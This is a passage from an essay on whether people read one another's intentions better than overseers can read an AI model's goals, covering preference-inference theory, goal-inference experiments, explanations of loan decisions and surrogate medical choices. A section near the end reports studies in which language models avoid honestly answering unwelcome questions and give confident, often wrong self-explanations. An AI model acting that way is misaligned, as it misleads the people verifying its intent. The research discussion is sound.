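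The commenter's point is closer to the theorem than it sounds. A label attached to an example is information from outside the behaviour, which the theorem requires. The commenter says such information is plentiful and easy to get, and I think that is probably right, at least for ordinary wants. Experiments on goal inference can test how much it helps an observer. But labels from ordinary cases do not settle doubtful ones, and a principal's unusual decision may be a doubtful case.

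### What inspecting the machine can add

A developer can examine an AI system's internals as well as its behaviour. Armstrong argues that this does not get round the theorem, because even an agent's full algorithm does not determine its goals.

*Learning human preferences* explains the reasoning by distinguishing three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge is the policy, or what the agent does in every situation. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm that produces the behaviour. Structured white-box knowledge also includes correct labels for the algorithm's parts, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, and simplicity is a good guide for choosing among them. But a single algorithm's parts can also be labelled in many ways, and simplicity again misleads when choosing among the labellings. One can shrink the "beliefs"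 and "preferences" to wires that only pass signals along, and call everything else the action selector. This labelling is simpler than a sensible one because it doesn't require specifying where each part ends, and it amounts to the indifferent planner again.

The neighbour's case shows how it can be unclear whether to label something in the brain a belief or a desire. Suppose a scientist finds a quantity in her brain that rises when the sky is grey and, once high enough, makes her reach for the umbrella. It could be her estimate of the chance of rain, which is a belief, or her desire for the umbrella, since the connections between what she sees and what she does are the same in both cases.

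Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside the agent does help. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money, in which case her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls because it is above one half. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by losing, in which case her algorithm estimates the chance from his behaviour and calls because it is below one half. Anyone who can read her algorithm can tell which motive she has.

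The example works only if the variable named "P_win" stands for the chance of winning, and neither brains nor neural networks come with named variables. Armstrong concedes in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that the doubt about Alice doesn't really persist, since one could, for example, see what she does when she knows Bob's cards. But an observer who settles the matter that way is already treating her as a human with human wants.

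The theorem does not rule out learning an AI model's goals by inspecting it. The developer of a neural network has nearly complete white-box access, but no labels for which internal quantities are beliefs and which are preferences. She can supply the labels by making assumptions about what beliefs and preferences are like. *Learning human preferences* suggests, for example, that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. Another assumption might be that a belief about rain affects everything that rain is relevant to. If the scientist turned up the quantity in the neighbour's brain and the neighbour reached for the umbrella, closed the windows and cancelled a picnic, most people would call it a belief about rain. If the neighbour only reached for the umbrella, it would look more like a desire. Each such assumption rules out many labellings, and a false label will tend to conflict with some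 of these assumptions.

These assumptions come from human folk psychology, and an auditor has to hope that they suit the model. The position is nearly the reverse with another person. An observer knows very little about the algorithm in that person's head but already has labels that usually fit, because human minds are much alike.

The number of assumptions an auditor would need is unknown. *Learning human preferences* describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, a few assumptions are enough for an algorithm to learn the human theory of mind and sort a brain into plausible parts. In the pessimistic one, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even many examples cannot separate them. In the discussion below the essay, its author says the question is worth investigating empirically.

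## Guessing the purpose of everyday actions

Experiments can measure how well shared assumptions help people guess each other's intentions. These assumptions should work best for ordinary actions in plain view. For example, when a man reaches for a bottle of water at lunch, he knows what he wants, he has no reason to hide it, and everyone watching has done the same thing many times. The reply from everyday life depends on observers guessing correctly in cases like this. Even if they do, their method may not work for decisions that few people have faced.

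### Working backwards from an action

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that observers reason backwards from what someone does to what she wants. An observer assumes that people take roughly the most efficient route to their goals. He considers how likely the actions would be under each possible goal, and also how common each goal is. Bayes' rule combines the two:

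P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The left-hand side is the probability of a goal given the actions. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the product on the right for each goal, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a woman crossing a park comes to a long wall with an open gate. The café is straight ahead through the gate, and the station is beyond the far end of the wall. She ignores the gate and walks round the wall. Suppose also that 70% of people who cross the park are going to the café and 30% to the station. Of these, 10% of the café-goers and 80% of the station-goers would walk round. Multiplying each base rate by the share who would walk round gives 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for the café and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for the station. Dividing each by their sum gives 23% for the café and 77% for the station, whereas an observer who knew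 only the base rates would have guessed the café.

The same detour is less informative when few people share her goal. If only 5% of people who cross the park are going to the station, the products are 0.095 and 0.04, and the café remains the better guess at about 70%. The observer has reasoned correctly and will be right about most people who walk round the wall, but he is wrong about this woman. More evidence would correct him, such as seeing her start to run when a train came in. But if she is going to look at a bird's nest and he has never considered that possibility, he has in effect given it a probability of zero, and no evidence will raise it.

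The efficiency assumption is the sort that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem requires. Without it, the observer has no reason to think that station-goers walk round the wall more often than café-goers, so he can learn nothing from the detour. Baker and colleagues make the assumption precise by specifying the planner almost completely. Until the agent reaches its goal, each step carries a penalty of one unit, or √2 if the step is diagonal, and the agent usually takes the option with the smallest penalty. A single number, β, sets how reliably it does so. With β at 2, the agent is about seven times less likely to choose an option whose penalty is one unit larger than another's (e² ≈ 7.4).

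### Aliens in a maze

In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants a dot moving across a grid, past a wall, towards one of three places marked A, B and C. The participants were told that the dot was an intelligent alien with goals. The animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. When the wall had a gap but the alien walked round the wall anyway, they thought the alien was less likely to be heading for B, which it could have reached faster through the gap.

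Sometimes an alien went round the wall as if towards A and then turned towards B. An observer can attribute the detour to clumsiness or to a change of mind, a small case of the theorem's trade-off between errors and goals. Baker and colleagues built a version of the model for each explanation. One assumed a single fixed goal and treated every detour as noise. Its predictions correlated with the participants' average ratings at 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. The other allowed goals to change occasionally and reached 0.97. In a second experiment, participants saw a whole path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. The correlations were 0.57 for the fixed-goal version and 0.95 for the other.

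The third experiment tested how people infer intermediate stops. A man who strays slightly from the direct way home may just be wandering, but if he passes the same shop whether he starts from the office or the doctor's, he probably means to go there. Twenty-three participants watched an alien take up to four paths and predicted its route from a new starting point. The predictions of a model that allowed for one intermediate stop had a correlation of 0.96 with theirs. Any path can be explained by adding enough stops, so the model gives complicated goals a lower prior probability and infers a stop only when the evidence outweighs this. Simplicity is a useful guide here because the efficiency assumption already specifies how goals lead to actions, whereas in the theorem simplicity could not single out the ordinary reading.

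The correlations are high partly because the task was easy. A much cruder rule, that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96 in the first experiment and 0.91 in the second. It went wrong mainly where the latest steps were ambiguous and the earlier ones were not. Averaging the ratings also hides how much individual participants disagreed. In the first two experiments, letters on the screen showed the possible goals, so participants didn't have to think of any themselves.

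More importantly for the reply, the experiments cannot show that people's interpretations are correct, because the aliens had no actual goals. They do show that people interpret movement in a similar way, which fits Armstrong's idea that everyone has much the same empathy module.

### Infants and a missing marker

Children start to interpret behaviour this way very early. Baker and colleagues cite work in which infants six to twelve months old expected even a moving shape to take the most efficient route to its goal when its surroundings changed. By age five, according to Liu and Spelke (2016), children attribute beliefs and desires to people by assuming that they plan to get the most benefit, but how this ability begins is still an open question.

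In one experiment, researchers could tell that infants had correctly guessed an adult's goal because they had chosen the goal themselves. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, a review, describes this 2006 study by Liszkowski and colleagues of children aged 12 to 18 months. An adult wrote on paper with a marker, which then fell off the table without the adult seeing it. When the adult began to search, the infants pointed to the marker or fetched it, and ignored other objects that might have distracted them.

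Children of that age cannot have learned much about goals by discussing them, so they must be born with some of the necessary assumptions or acquire them very quickly. But the adult's goal was about as easy to guess as any goal could be, since the children had just watched the adult use the marker.

### How often observers are right

In another experiment, *Predicting Intentions of a Familiar Significant Other Beyond the Mirror Neuron System*, Cacioppo, Juan and Monteleone (2017) gave adults a comparably simple task. They photographed hands reaching for everyday objects such as a phone or a bottle of water. The person reaching meant to use the object themselves, offer it to someone, or do something else with it, such as fill a glass. Twenty-four participants saw three pictures in quick succession and chose among these three intentions. They did better when the hand was their own or their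 romantic partner's than when it was a stranger's.

Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Even a high score would be weak evidence that people can predict an intention, because participants had two seconds to answer and, half a second in, they saw the last picture, which showed the hand completing the action.

Outside the laboratory, observers usually have to work out the possibilities for themselves, which is harder. The psychologist William Ickes developed a method for measuring this skill, which he called empathic accuracy. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds...* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. Researchers film a conversation and play it back to one of the speakers. Whenever the film stops, she writes down what she was thinking or feeling at that moment. An observer then watches the film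 with the same stops and writes down a guess at each one, and independent judges compare the guesses with what the speaker wrote. In one study of couples, *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, the judges gave two points for essentially the same content, one for similar content and none for different content. The observer's score is the percentage of available points earned.

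Ickes gave typical scores in an interview, Meet Innovators' *What Are The Evolutionary Reasons For Not Having 100% Empathy?* (2011). Strangers average about 20% in a first conversation and close friends about 30%, while married couples do as well as friends or slightly better. Hardly anyone scores above 60%. With a baseline of 5%, strangers achieve about a sixth of the possible improvement and close friends about a quarter. An observer who is partly right about two thoughts in five can also score 20%, so that score doesn't necessarily mean the observer was wrong about four in five.

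These figures probably understate how well people read intentions, because a passing thought about dinner counts as much as a plan to resign, and a verifier would rarely need to know about the former. The speaker's report may also be incomplete or mistaken, since she writes it from memory and may leave out whatever embarrasses her. But as Hodges and colleagues point out, nobody else can supply the right answer.

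Observers rely heavily on what the speaker says. In an experiment described in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021), people who only heard a conversation guessed the speaker's thoughts about as well as people who also saw it. Both groups clearly did better than a third group who watched the film with the words muffled. In a later experiment, even people who only read a transcript did better than people who had only the picture. Much of what feels like insight into a person therefore comes from listening to her, which works best when she says roughly what she is thinking. A language model also produces plenty of words, so if people are easier to read than a model in conversation, it must be largely because their words are a better guide to what they want.

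Knowing someone well does not always help. In the study of couples discussing a conflict, men scored 20% at guessing their partner's thoughts, about what Ickes reports for strangers, though the comparison is rough because different judges scored different studies. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* also cites evidence that people become less accurate when a correct reading would threaten the relationship, including an experiment in which partners talked about how attractive they found other people. Observers in that position may prefer not to know, so their mistakes do not show that the intention was hard to read. An outside verifier without that motive might do better, despite knowing the person less well.

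### Imagining and asking

People who cannot tell what someone else wants are often told to put themselves in that person's shoes. This amounts to deliberate simulation, and most people expect it to work. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) told 336 people about tests such as reading emotions from faces or guessing a partner's taste in films, and about two thirds predicted that imagining the other person's perspective would improve accuracy.

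Across 25 experiments, trying to imagine another person's point of view slightly reduced accuracy (average effect −0.23 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.32 to −0.13). Participants tended to rely less on their own point of view, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. The comparison groups were also trying to work out what someone else thought or felt, so the result shows that an extra effort of imagination adds nothing reliable to what an observer already knows, not that thinking about others is useless.

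The last experiment compared imagining with asking, using 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted how the other would respond to 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors used any method they liked. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it, and the rest first spent five minutes asking their partner about some or all of the statements. Afterwards, the predictors estimated how many answers they had got exactly right.

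| Method | Exactly right, out of 20 | Their own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half the statements (two groups) | 6.4 and 7.4 | 13.5 and 14.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Random guessing would give about 2.8 correct answers, according to The World (2015), which reported on a test of the same kind. So ten years together added about two correct answers, and five minutes of questions added nearly four more. The difference in correct answers between those who imagined and those who used any method could be due to chance, but the guesses of those who imagined were also further off on average, and that difference was statistically significant.

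Counting only exact answers gives no credit to someone who predicts "agree" when the answer is "strongly agree". The correlation between predicted and actual answers, which gives some credit for near misses, was 0.50 for people who used any method, 0.39 for those who imagined and 0.81 for those who asked about everything. It is hard to say how much of the 0.50 came from insight into the partner. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which married people would have predicted each other more accurately if they had assumed that their spouse agreed with them.

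Asking about half the statements improved accuracy only for those statements. The questionnaire's items were deliberately unrelated, so people could infer little about one answer from another. A person's wants in real life are probably more closely related. Still, a verifier who asks a principal about some of her wishes should not assume he understands the rest.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On average, they thought they had got 13.7 answers right and had actually got 6.2. Those who had just heard their partner's views were barely more confident than those who had guessed, and the experiment found no significant link between how well people did and how well they thought they had done. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of this field, also reports that asking is the most widely effective method, and that people seem largely unable to tell when they are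 using a good one. An observer who relies on his sense of knowing someone is therefore unlikely to notice that he ought to ask her. Opinions about household debt are very different from high-stakes decisions, though, and how well couples know each other's medical wishes is a separate question.

### How far the assumptions travel

Most of these participants came from a few rich countries, and many were students. Observers may agree because they share a culture. If so, they could be much worse at guessing the intentions of people from other cultures.

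Hodges and Kezer tested this on a small scale by filming nine men who had grown up in the Middle East and were studying in the United States, then asking 326 White American undergraduates to infer the men's thoughts at particular moments. Students who relied on stereotypes of Middle Eastern men did better, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. This may be because the stereotypes were less negative than they had anticipated. Students whose guesses stayed close to what the man was saying also did better.

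A roughly accurate stereotype can help in the same way as the base rate in the park. In an earlier study, observers were often right when they guessed that new mothers were thinking about lost sleep or how much they loved their babies. The stereotype helped most when the mother's thought was typical, and it would be a poor guide to an unusual one.

Anthropological evidence suggests larger differences. *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment* (Barrett et al., 2016) compared eight small-scale societies with two Western ones. The researchers asked people to judge stories about wrongs such as theft, and varied whether the wrongdoer had acted on purpose. People in all ten societies took intentions into account to some degree, but how much they did so differed greatly between societies.

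This is evidence about how much intentions matter to people when they assign blame, and someone can read an intention correctly and still not accept it as an excuse. But it does undermine one assumption about what people have in common, because a verifier who assumes that everyone forgives accidents as readily as he does will misjudge what some people want done about them.

People in several Pacific societies say that it is impossible, or at least very difficult, to know what is in another person's mind. Anthropologists call this doctrine the opacity of other minds. In some of these communities, it is improper to speculate aloud about what someone else is thinking. Taken literally, the doctrine contradicts the claim that reading one another is part of human nature.

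A defender of the reply can argue that people may be able to tell what others think even where there is a norm against saying it. For example, a woman who would never say why her neighbour left the village may still know exactly where to find him. This is plausible, since hardly anyone could cook, trade or bring up children with others without anticipating what they were about to do.

Such a norm could still affect how the skill develops. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning* reports that children whose parents often talk about mental states learn to understand other minds earlier. This is a correlation, and it suggests that other children learn later, not that they never learn. A more immediate difficulty for a verifier is that, under this norm, neighbours who could tell him what someone intends may decline to, so he would have to ask the person herself.

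## Officials who give reasons and algorithms that are explained

Asking people what they intend works better than guessing, and many offices do it routinely. For example, an illustrator applies to a bank for a loan, and the loan officer refuses, telling her that her income is too irregular. A year later, the bank has replaced him with a trained model, which also rejects her application. A second program reports that irregular income counted most heavily against her.

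Philosophers disagree about whether she should demand more of the model than she did of the officer. They disagree partly about legibility, since she should be able to learn from a stated reason what the decision was based on and what would have changed it.

### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, support some kind of right to an explanation. But they object to regulators asking for the inner workings of an algorithm when nobody has ever asked a loan officer to explain how his brain works. One of their examples is a 2018 report in which a committee of the British House of Lords said that AI systems that substantially affect people's lives should not be used until they can fully explain their decisions.

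They argue that the officer's reason reveals little about how he decided. People are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. They quote a researcher who thinks that human credit checkers decide largely in the first few seconds, and that well-groomed applicants have a better chance than dishevelled ones. A judge may decide which outcome is fair and then look for a precedent to support it, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's opinion of whether a witness was truthful. People also accept reasons without examining them. In a well-known 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue when she added the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

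Zerilli and colleagues conclude that an algorithm's explanation, like a person's, need only name the considerations and roughly how much each one counted. This is explanation from Dennett's intentional stance. The bank could tell the illustrator how far each factor helped or hurt her, how many people like her got a loan, or what happened to a similar borrower in the past. It could also tell her what would have qualified her, such as two more years of accounts. They think the strictness of the standard should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or an algorithm decides. They allow an exception if algorithms become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since regulators could then reasonably expect more of them.

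Their evidence shows that officials sometimes give false reasons. To establish that a model's explanations are no worse, they would need figures for how often each is false, and they give none.

The double standard seems to be real. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports on work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people worry less about human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand them. The couples who overestimated how well they knew each other made a similar mistake. But it can still be sensible to demand explanations of algorithms, even if the demand starts from an illusion.

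Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that the model may be as transparent as the officer but denies that the bank can therefore treat them alike. His reason is that the hidden part of human decision-making is much the same in everyone, changes slowly and is relatively safe, while AI systems vary widely and change fast. His extreme example is the fear that a future AI system might follow its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, which no official would do, whatever their hidden motives. He also expects people to go on being racist in predictable ways, while algorithms find new ways to be racist and to hide it.

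Hill's point fits the idea that shared priors help an observer, though he doesn't measure how uniform people are. The illustrator can list reasons the officer might not be telling her, such as that he disliked her clothes or accent, or had slept badly. She can make a similar list for the model, but she has much less reason to think the list includes the true factor.

### When the stated reason is not enough

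Günther and Kasirzadeh, two philosophers who reply to Zerilli and colleagues, defend a stricter standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation. One is a design fault, and their example is the Lion Air crash that killed 189 people. The stability system of the Boeing 737 Max relied heavily on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down. In the language of beliefs and desires, the system believed that the plane was climbing and decided to correct this. That description is fair, but an engineer couldn't learn from it what to repair. The bank would have a similar problem if its model treated every missing month in the illustrator's records as a month without income. The explanation "irregular income" would correctly name what the model went by but hide the mistake.

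Human behaviour can also result from a malfunction. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention coprolalia, a neurological symptom that makes people swear involuntarily. Nobody who knew of the condition would attribute the swearing to a wish to insult. But neuroscience can seldom explain a human decision in terms of its mechanism, whereas engineers can often explain an algorithm's decision that way. Engineers can also change the algorithm, which makes them responsible for it. The stricter standard for algorithms is therefore a default, and Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that other considerations can outweigh it.

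This argument sets a higher standard for the model than for the officer, partly because more of the model can be inspected. It gives the illustrator no reason to think she can read the officer's goals any better than the model's.

Their other argument does. They imagine an image classifier with 1,200 inputs, one for each pixel, whose verdict depends on a quantity such as

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅.

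No everyday concept corresponds to this quantity, so nobody can say what the system "believes" about the picture. Another program may approximate it in plain words, but people can't check those words against a quantity they can't interpret. If the bank's model works like this, "irregular income" may be only the nearest English phrase for the quantity it used.

A bank could still learn a good deal about the model by resubmitting the illustrator's application a thousand times, with steadier earnings or a different address, and seeing which changes reverse the refusal. It could hardly do that with the officer, who would remember the illustrator. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, thinks common explanation methods give developers and researchers ways to check an automatic classifier's decisions. So if the bank cooperates, a verifier can test the model's stated reason more thoroughly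 than the officer's.

### Reasons that change the person who gives them

The same philosopher made a different case for trusting the officer two years earlier, in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022). Peters grants that the officer's stated reason may have had nothing to do with the refusal, and looks at what happens after he gives it.

When the officer says that her income was too irregular, he also commits himself to turning down other people for irregular income. His colleagues will expect him to apply the same standard, and they will call him inconsistent if he approves a man with equally irregular earnings the next day. To avoid this, he monitors his own decisions. The reason then starts to influence those decisions, even if it did not influence the first one, and people who use it to predict what he will decide become more accurate over time.

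Philosophers call this mindshaping. On the more traditional view, someone who says what she believes or wants is detecting a state she is already in, either directly or by interpreting herself much as an outsider would. On the mindshaping view, she is often also committing herself to think and act as her statement implies. Other people train her from childhood to match her words and actions, because this makes it easier to coordinate with her. Her statement can thus become true after she makes it.

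Peters takes his evidence partly from experiments that defenders of equal opacity also use. Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive, secretly swapped the pictures, and then asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice, and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Defenders of equal opacity think this suggests that people have no better access to the causes of their decisions than an explanation program has to the causes of a neural network's. But when participants later chose between the same faces again, they kept picking the one they had defended. Strandberg and colleagues similarly misled people about how they had rated a policy statement. The altered attitude was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

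These participants kept to a choice that they believed they had made, but this doesn't show that people also keep to a *reason*. A man who says that he chose a face for its smile may go on choosing it without caring about smiles in anyone else. Peters argues from ordinary life that most people do live up to their stated reasons, because those who act against them are criticised and such criticism is not very common. That is weaker support than the experiments give for choices, because inconsistency is hard to spot, as it is for the illustrator, who never sees the officer's other files.

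The bank's explanation program cannot influence the model in this way. Programs such as LIME change details of an application, record how the model's output changes, and fit a simple formula to the results. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while its explanation program cites age because the two are correlated in the records. The officer might mistake his own reasons in the same way and then come to act on the ones he gave, but the program's explanation stays wrong until a programmer corrects it. Forcing the model to follow the simple formula would be pointless, because the bank could then use the formula alone.

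Peters also trusts the officer's hunches more than Zerilli and colleagues do. After years of working through accounts by explicit rules, an officer may see at a glance that a business is failing but no longer be able to say how he knows. His intuition is opaque, but it grew out of reasoning that he and others once checked. Peters admits that prejudices can become habits in the same way, so this history is a reason to trust an intuition only where the training was sound.

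He claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than algorithms, and he knew of no study comparing the predictive accuracy of their explanations. Still, his argument identifies a risk. People have learned to trust those who give reasons, because such people usually try to live up to them, and they can come to trust a machine's explanation in the same way when it doesn't deserve it. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) give a similar warning about the law in *The Case Against Explainability*. They find that explanations of AI decisions fail at, or are unsuited to, three of the functions that giving reasons serves in law, and that a right to such explanations could sometimes do people more harm than good.

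### A decision that will not recur

If Peters is right, a stated reason becomes more reliable through the decisions that follow it. The illustrator came to the bank in paint-stained clothes and suspects that her appearance was the real problem. Later decisions about other scruffy applicants with steady incomes can help a verifier tell whether the officer goes by income or appearance. Suppose an officer who goes by income approves 90% of these applicants, and one who goes by appearance approves 30%. A verifier who starts out undecided between the two should be 75% confident that the officer goes by income after seeing one such applicant approved. Five approvals in a row would raise that confidence to 99.6%, but if no such applicants came, the verifier's confidence would stay at 50%.

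Self-regulation makes even the five approvals ambiguous. The officer may have refused the illustrator because of her clothes and then judged everyone else on income because he had said that was his criterion. The verifier has learned how the officer decides now, which is useful to the next applicant, but much less about why he refused the illustrator. Peters himself says that a commitment cannot change the cause of a past decision.

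Suppose the officer faces a decision that will come up only once in his career, whether to lend a flooded town the money to rebuild. He refuses, and explains that the town's tax receipts are too low. He will never have a second flooded town to treat consistently, so a verifier can't compare his decisions. This is a serious gap in the argument, though it comes more from the rarity of the decision than from its high stakes. Doctors and judges make grave decisions every week, and Peters expects reasons to be most reliable in fields like theirs, where others regularly check them. His argument is least useful for decisions that are both grave and rare, like a merger or a war.

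The timing of the officer's reason matters a good deal. If he tells the town beforehand that he will go by its tax receipts, he commits himself while the decision is still open, so self-regulation can affect the decision. But for many one-off decisions, officials give reasons only afterwards.

A defender of human reasons can answer that reputation, the law and promises bind the officer even if he never sees another flood. Reputation carries over to decisions unlike the first one. If he says that he never lends more than a borrower can repay out of income, people will hold him to it when he considers a loan for a harbour or a school. But a reason that covers so many cases explains little about what decided this one. A more specific reason, such as "This council would waste the money", explains much more but commits him to almost nothing once the council is gone.

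The law can constrain him more. Where officials have to give reasons, a court can overturn a decision that the reasons don't support. Peters reports that another philosopher, Maclure, bases his own objection to equal opacity on such institutional checks, which may make up for the weaknesses of individuals. Zerilli and colleagues reply that rights of appeal are narrow and that judges have biases too. A more basic problem is that the court examines the stated reason. An officer who rejected the town because he detests its mayor can cite the tax receipts, and if they are in fact low, his decision will stand. The prospect of review even gives him a motive to conceal the real reason.

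Promises work better, because they don't depend on motives. If the officer promises to lend once the town raises its property tax, the town can plan around that, whatever he thinks of the mayor. A verifier can predict what the officer will do without knowing what he wants, and that is often all the town needs. But it would not be enough to check intent alignment. Some people also may not have made a relevant promise, such as a principal deciding whether to move abroad for a job.

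It is less clear whom a machine's promises bind. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that, because speech creates commitments and entitlements, responsibility for a chatbot's statements seems to belong to the chatbot itself. The choice is then to deny that chatbots really speak or to stretch the notion of responsibility to fit them. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad asks whether a language model that explains itself takes on any commitments or merely produces text in the form of reasons.

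The bank can get round this in practice by making the commitment on its model's behalf. It could publish the reasons the model is supposed to act on, compare them with the model's refusals, and retrain the model when they diverge. Peters sets such combinations of people and algorithms aside and compares a single person with a single system, but the feedback he finds missing from the machine could come from the institution around it, as it partly does for the officer.

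### Whether language models act as they say

Peters was writing about systems in which one program decides and another explains. A language model can do both, and a reason it gives stays in the text it reads before its next decision. In principle, the stated reason could then regulate its later conduct.

A model can have some insight into how it makes choices. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as apartments on behalf of imaginary agents, each with randomly generated preferences. When asked how heavily they were weighing each feature, the models gave moderately accurate answers. Because the preferences were random, the models could not have reached this accuracy just by reporting what most people care about in an apartment.

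Other work compares the principles a model endorses in general terms (its stated preferences) with the choices it makes in particular cases (its revealed preferences). Economists have long made the same distinction for people, whose choices also depart from what they say they prefer. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applied the distinction to language models and found a divergence that *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes as substantial.

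The size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026), 24 models compared 16 values in pairs, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side both times, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely, and for one large Llama model it was about 0.2. That model's correlation rose to about 0.7 when it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the general questions, which removed the comparisons on which it had no firm view. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. Much of the gap may therefore reflect unsettled preferences rather than false reports.

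The same study came close to testing self-regulation. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. If stating a preference were enough to make a model follow it, the model's choices should have moved towards the ranking. A few models improved modestly, but many got worse, including all the Claude models in the test. Earlier work that they cite had found a gain of about 23% with three values and only 4% with six, so a list of 16 may be hard to apply. Also, nobody was there to object when a model departed from its ranking, and Peters thinks such objections are what make people consistent. The result suggests that a written reminder doesn't have the effect of a commitment, but it doesn't rule out that training or criticism could.

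Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, criticise earlier tests for using dilemmas in which a model's choice has no consequences for it. They made 20 models begin or carry out the tasks they chose. All 20 strongly avoided questions when the asker would probably not welcome an honest answer. A verifier who only checked whether a model's statements were true could miss this, because a model says nothing false by picking a different question. The models also agreed with one another more than Hill's picture of diverse AI systems would suggest. For a typical pair, the rankings of ten kinds of question correlated at about 0.79, though agreement was weaker on occupational tasks. If language models share preferences to this extent, people could in time develop reasonable priors about them.

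The illustrator most wants to know whether a model's explanation would help her predict its decision on a different application. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested this by having five other models, from weak to very strong, predict how a model would respond to altered versions of an input, with or without its explanation of what it had done. For both models tested, a small and a large Qwen, the explanations did not improve the predictions. After the researchers trained the two models to explain themselves, the explanations helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Another 2026 study, by Mayne and colleagues, found that explanations did help, perhaps because it used different tasks. Questionnaires seem to have a similar weakness. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) cites a finding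 that models' self-reports largely failed to predict their behavior in open-ended tasks.

A loan officer could take the same test. Half the observers would read a batch of his decisions with his reasons, the other half would read the decisions alone, and both groups would predict his next decisions. If the observers who had seen the reasons did no better, his explanations would be no more useful to the illustrator than the Qwen models' explanations were to their predictors. If they did better only on decisions he made after giving the reasons, that would be good evidence for Peters's view.

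## Relatives who decide for patients

Doctors sometimes need to know what a patient wants when she can no longer tell them. Suppose a retired teacher has a severe stroke, falls into a coma and then develops pneumonia. Antibiotics might keep her alive, but she may never wake up. The doctor asks her husband what to do. He has to choose what she would have chosen if she could still decide, even if he would want something different for himself or thinks something else is best for her. Lawyers and ethicists call this standard substituted judgment, and the person who applies it a surrogate.

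*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* describes the ethical framework behind many Western laws, in which a surrogate first follows any written instructions from the patient. If there are none, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, which means trying to decide as the patient would have. The surrogate considers the patient's best interests only when little is known about the patient's wishes. In the United States, at least 70% of deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment, and only about 5% of these patients can make that decision themselves.

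The husband is trying to verify what his wife would want, and he has decades of evidence about her. The stakes are very high, and usually neither of them has faced such a decision before. If shared priors and long acquaintance let people read each other's intentions in unusual cases, he should do well. His task differs from reading an ordinary intention in one respect, because his wife may never have formed an intention about antibiotics in a coma, so he has to work out what she would have intended.

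### How often surrogates are right

A comatose patient cannot say whether her husband chose correctly, so researchers use imagined cases. They describe a situation to someone who can still communicate, ask what she would want, and separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer. In one scenario, she has been in a coma for months after a stroke, cannot breathe without a machine and will probably not wake up. The researchers ask both people whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped.

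Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies of this kind, which together covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They only had to say whether the patient would accept or refuse a treatment, so guessing at random would have been right about half the time.

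Surrogates chosen by the patient were barely more accurate than those assigned by law (69% versus 68%), according to *Can surrogates really know patients' wishes?*, a newsletter article about the review. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help either, though only two of the studies had examined this. In one of them, surrogates did slightly worse after the conversation. David Wendler, who co-wrote the review, suspected that such conversations are too general to capture the complexity of real cases.

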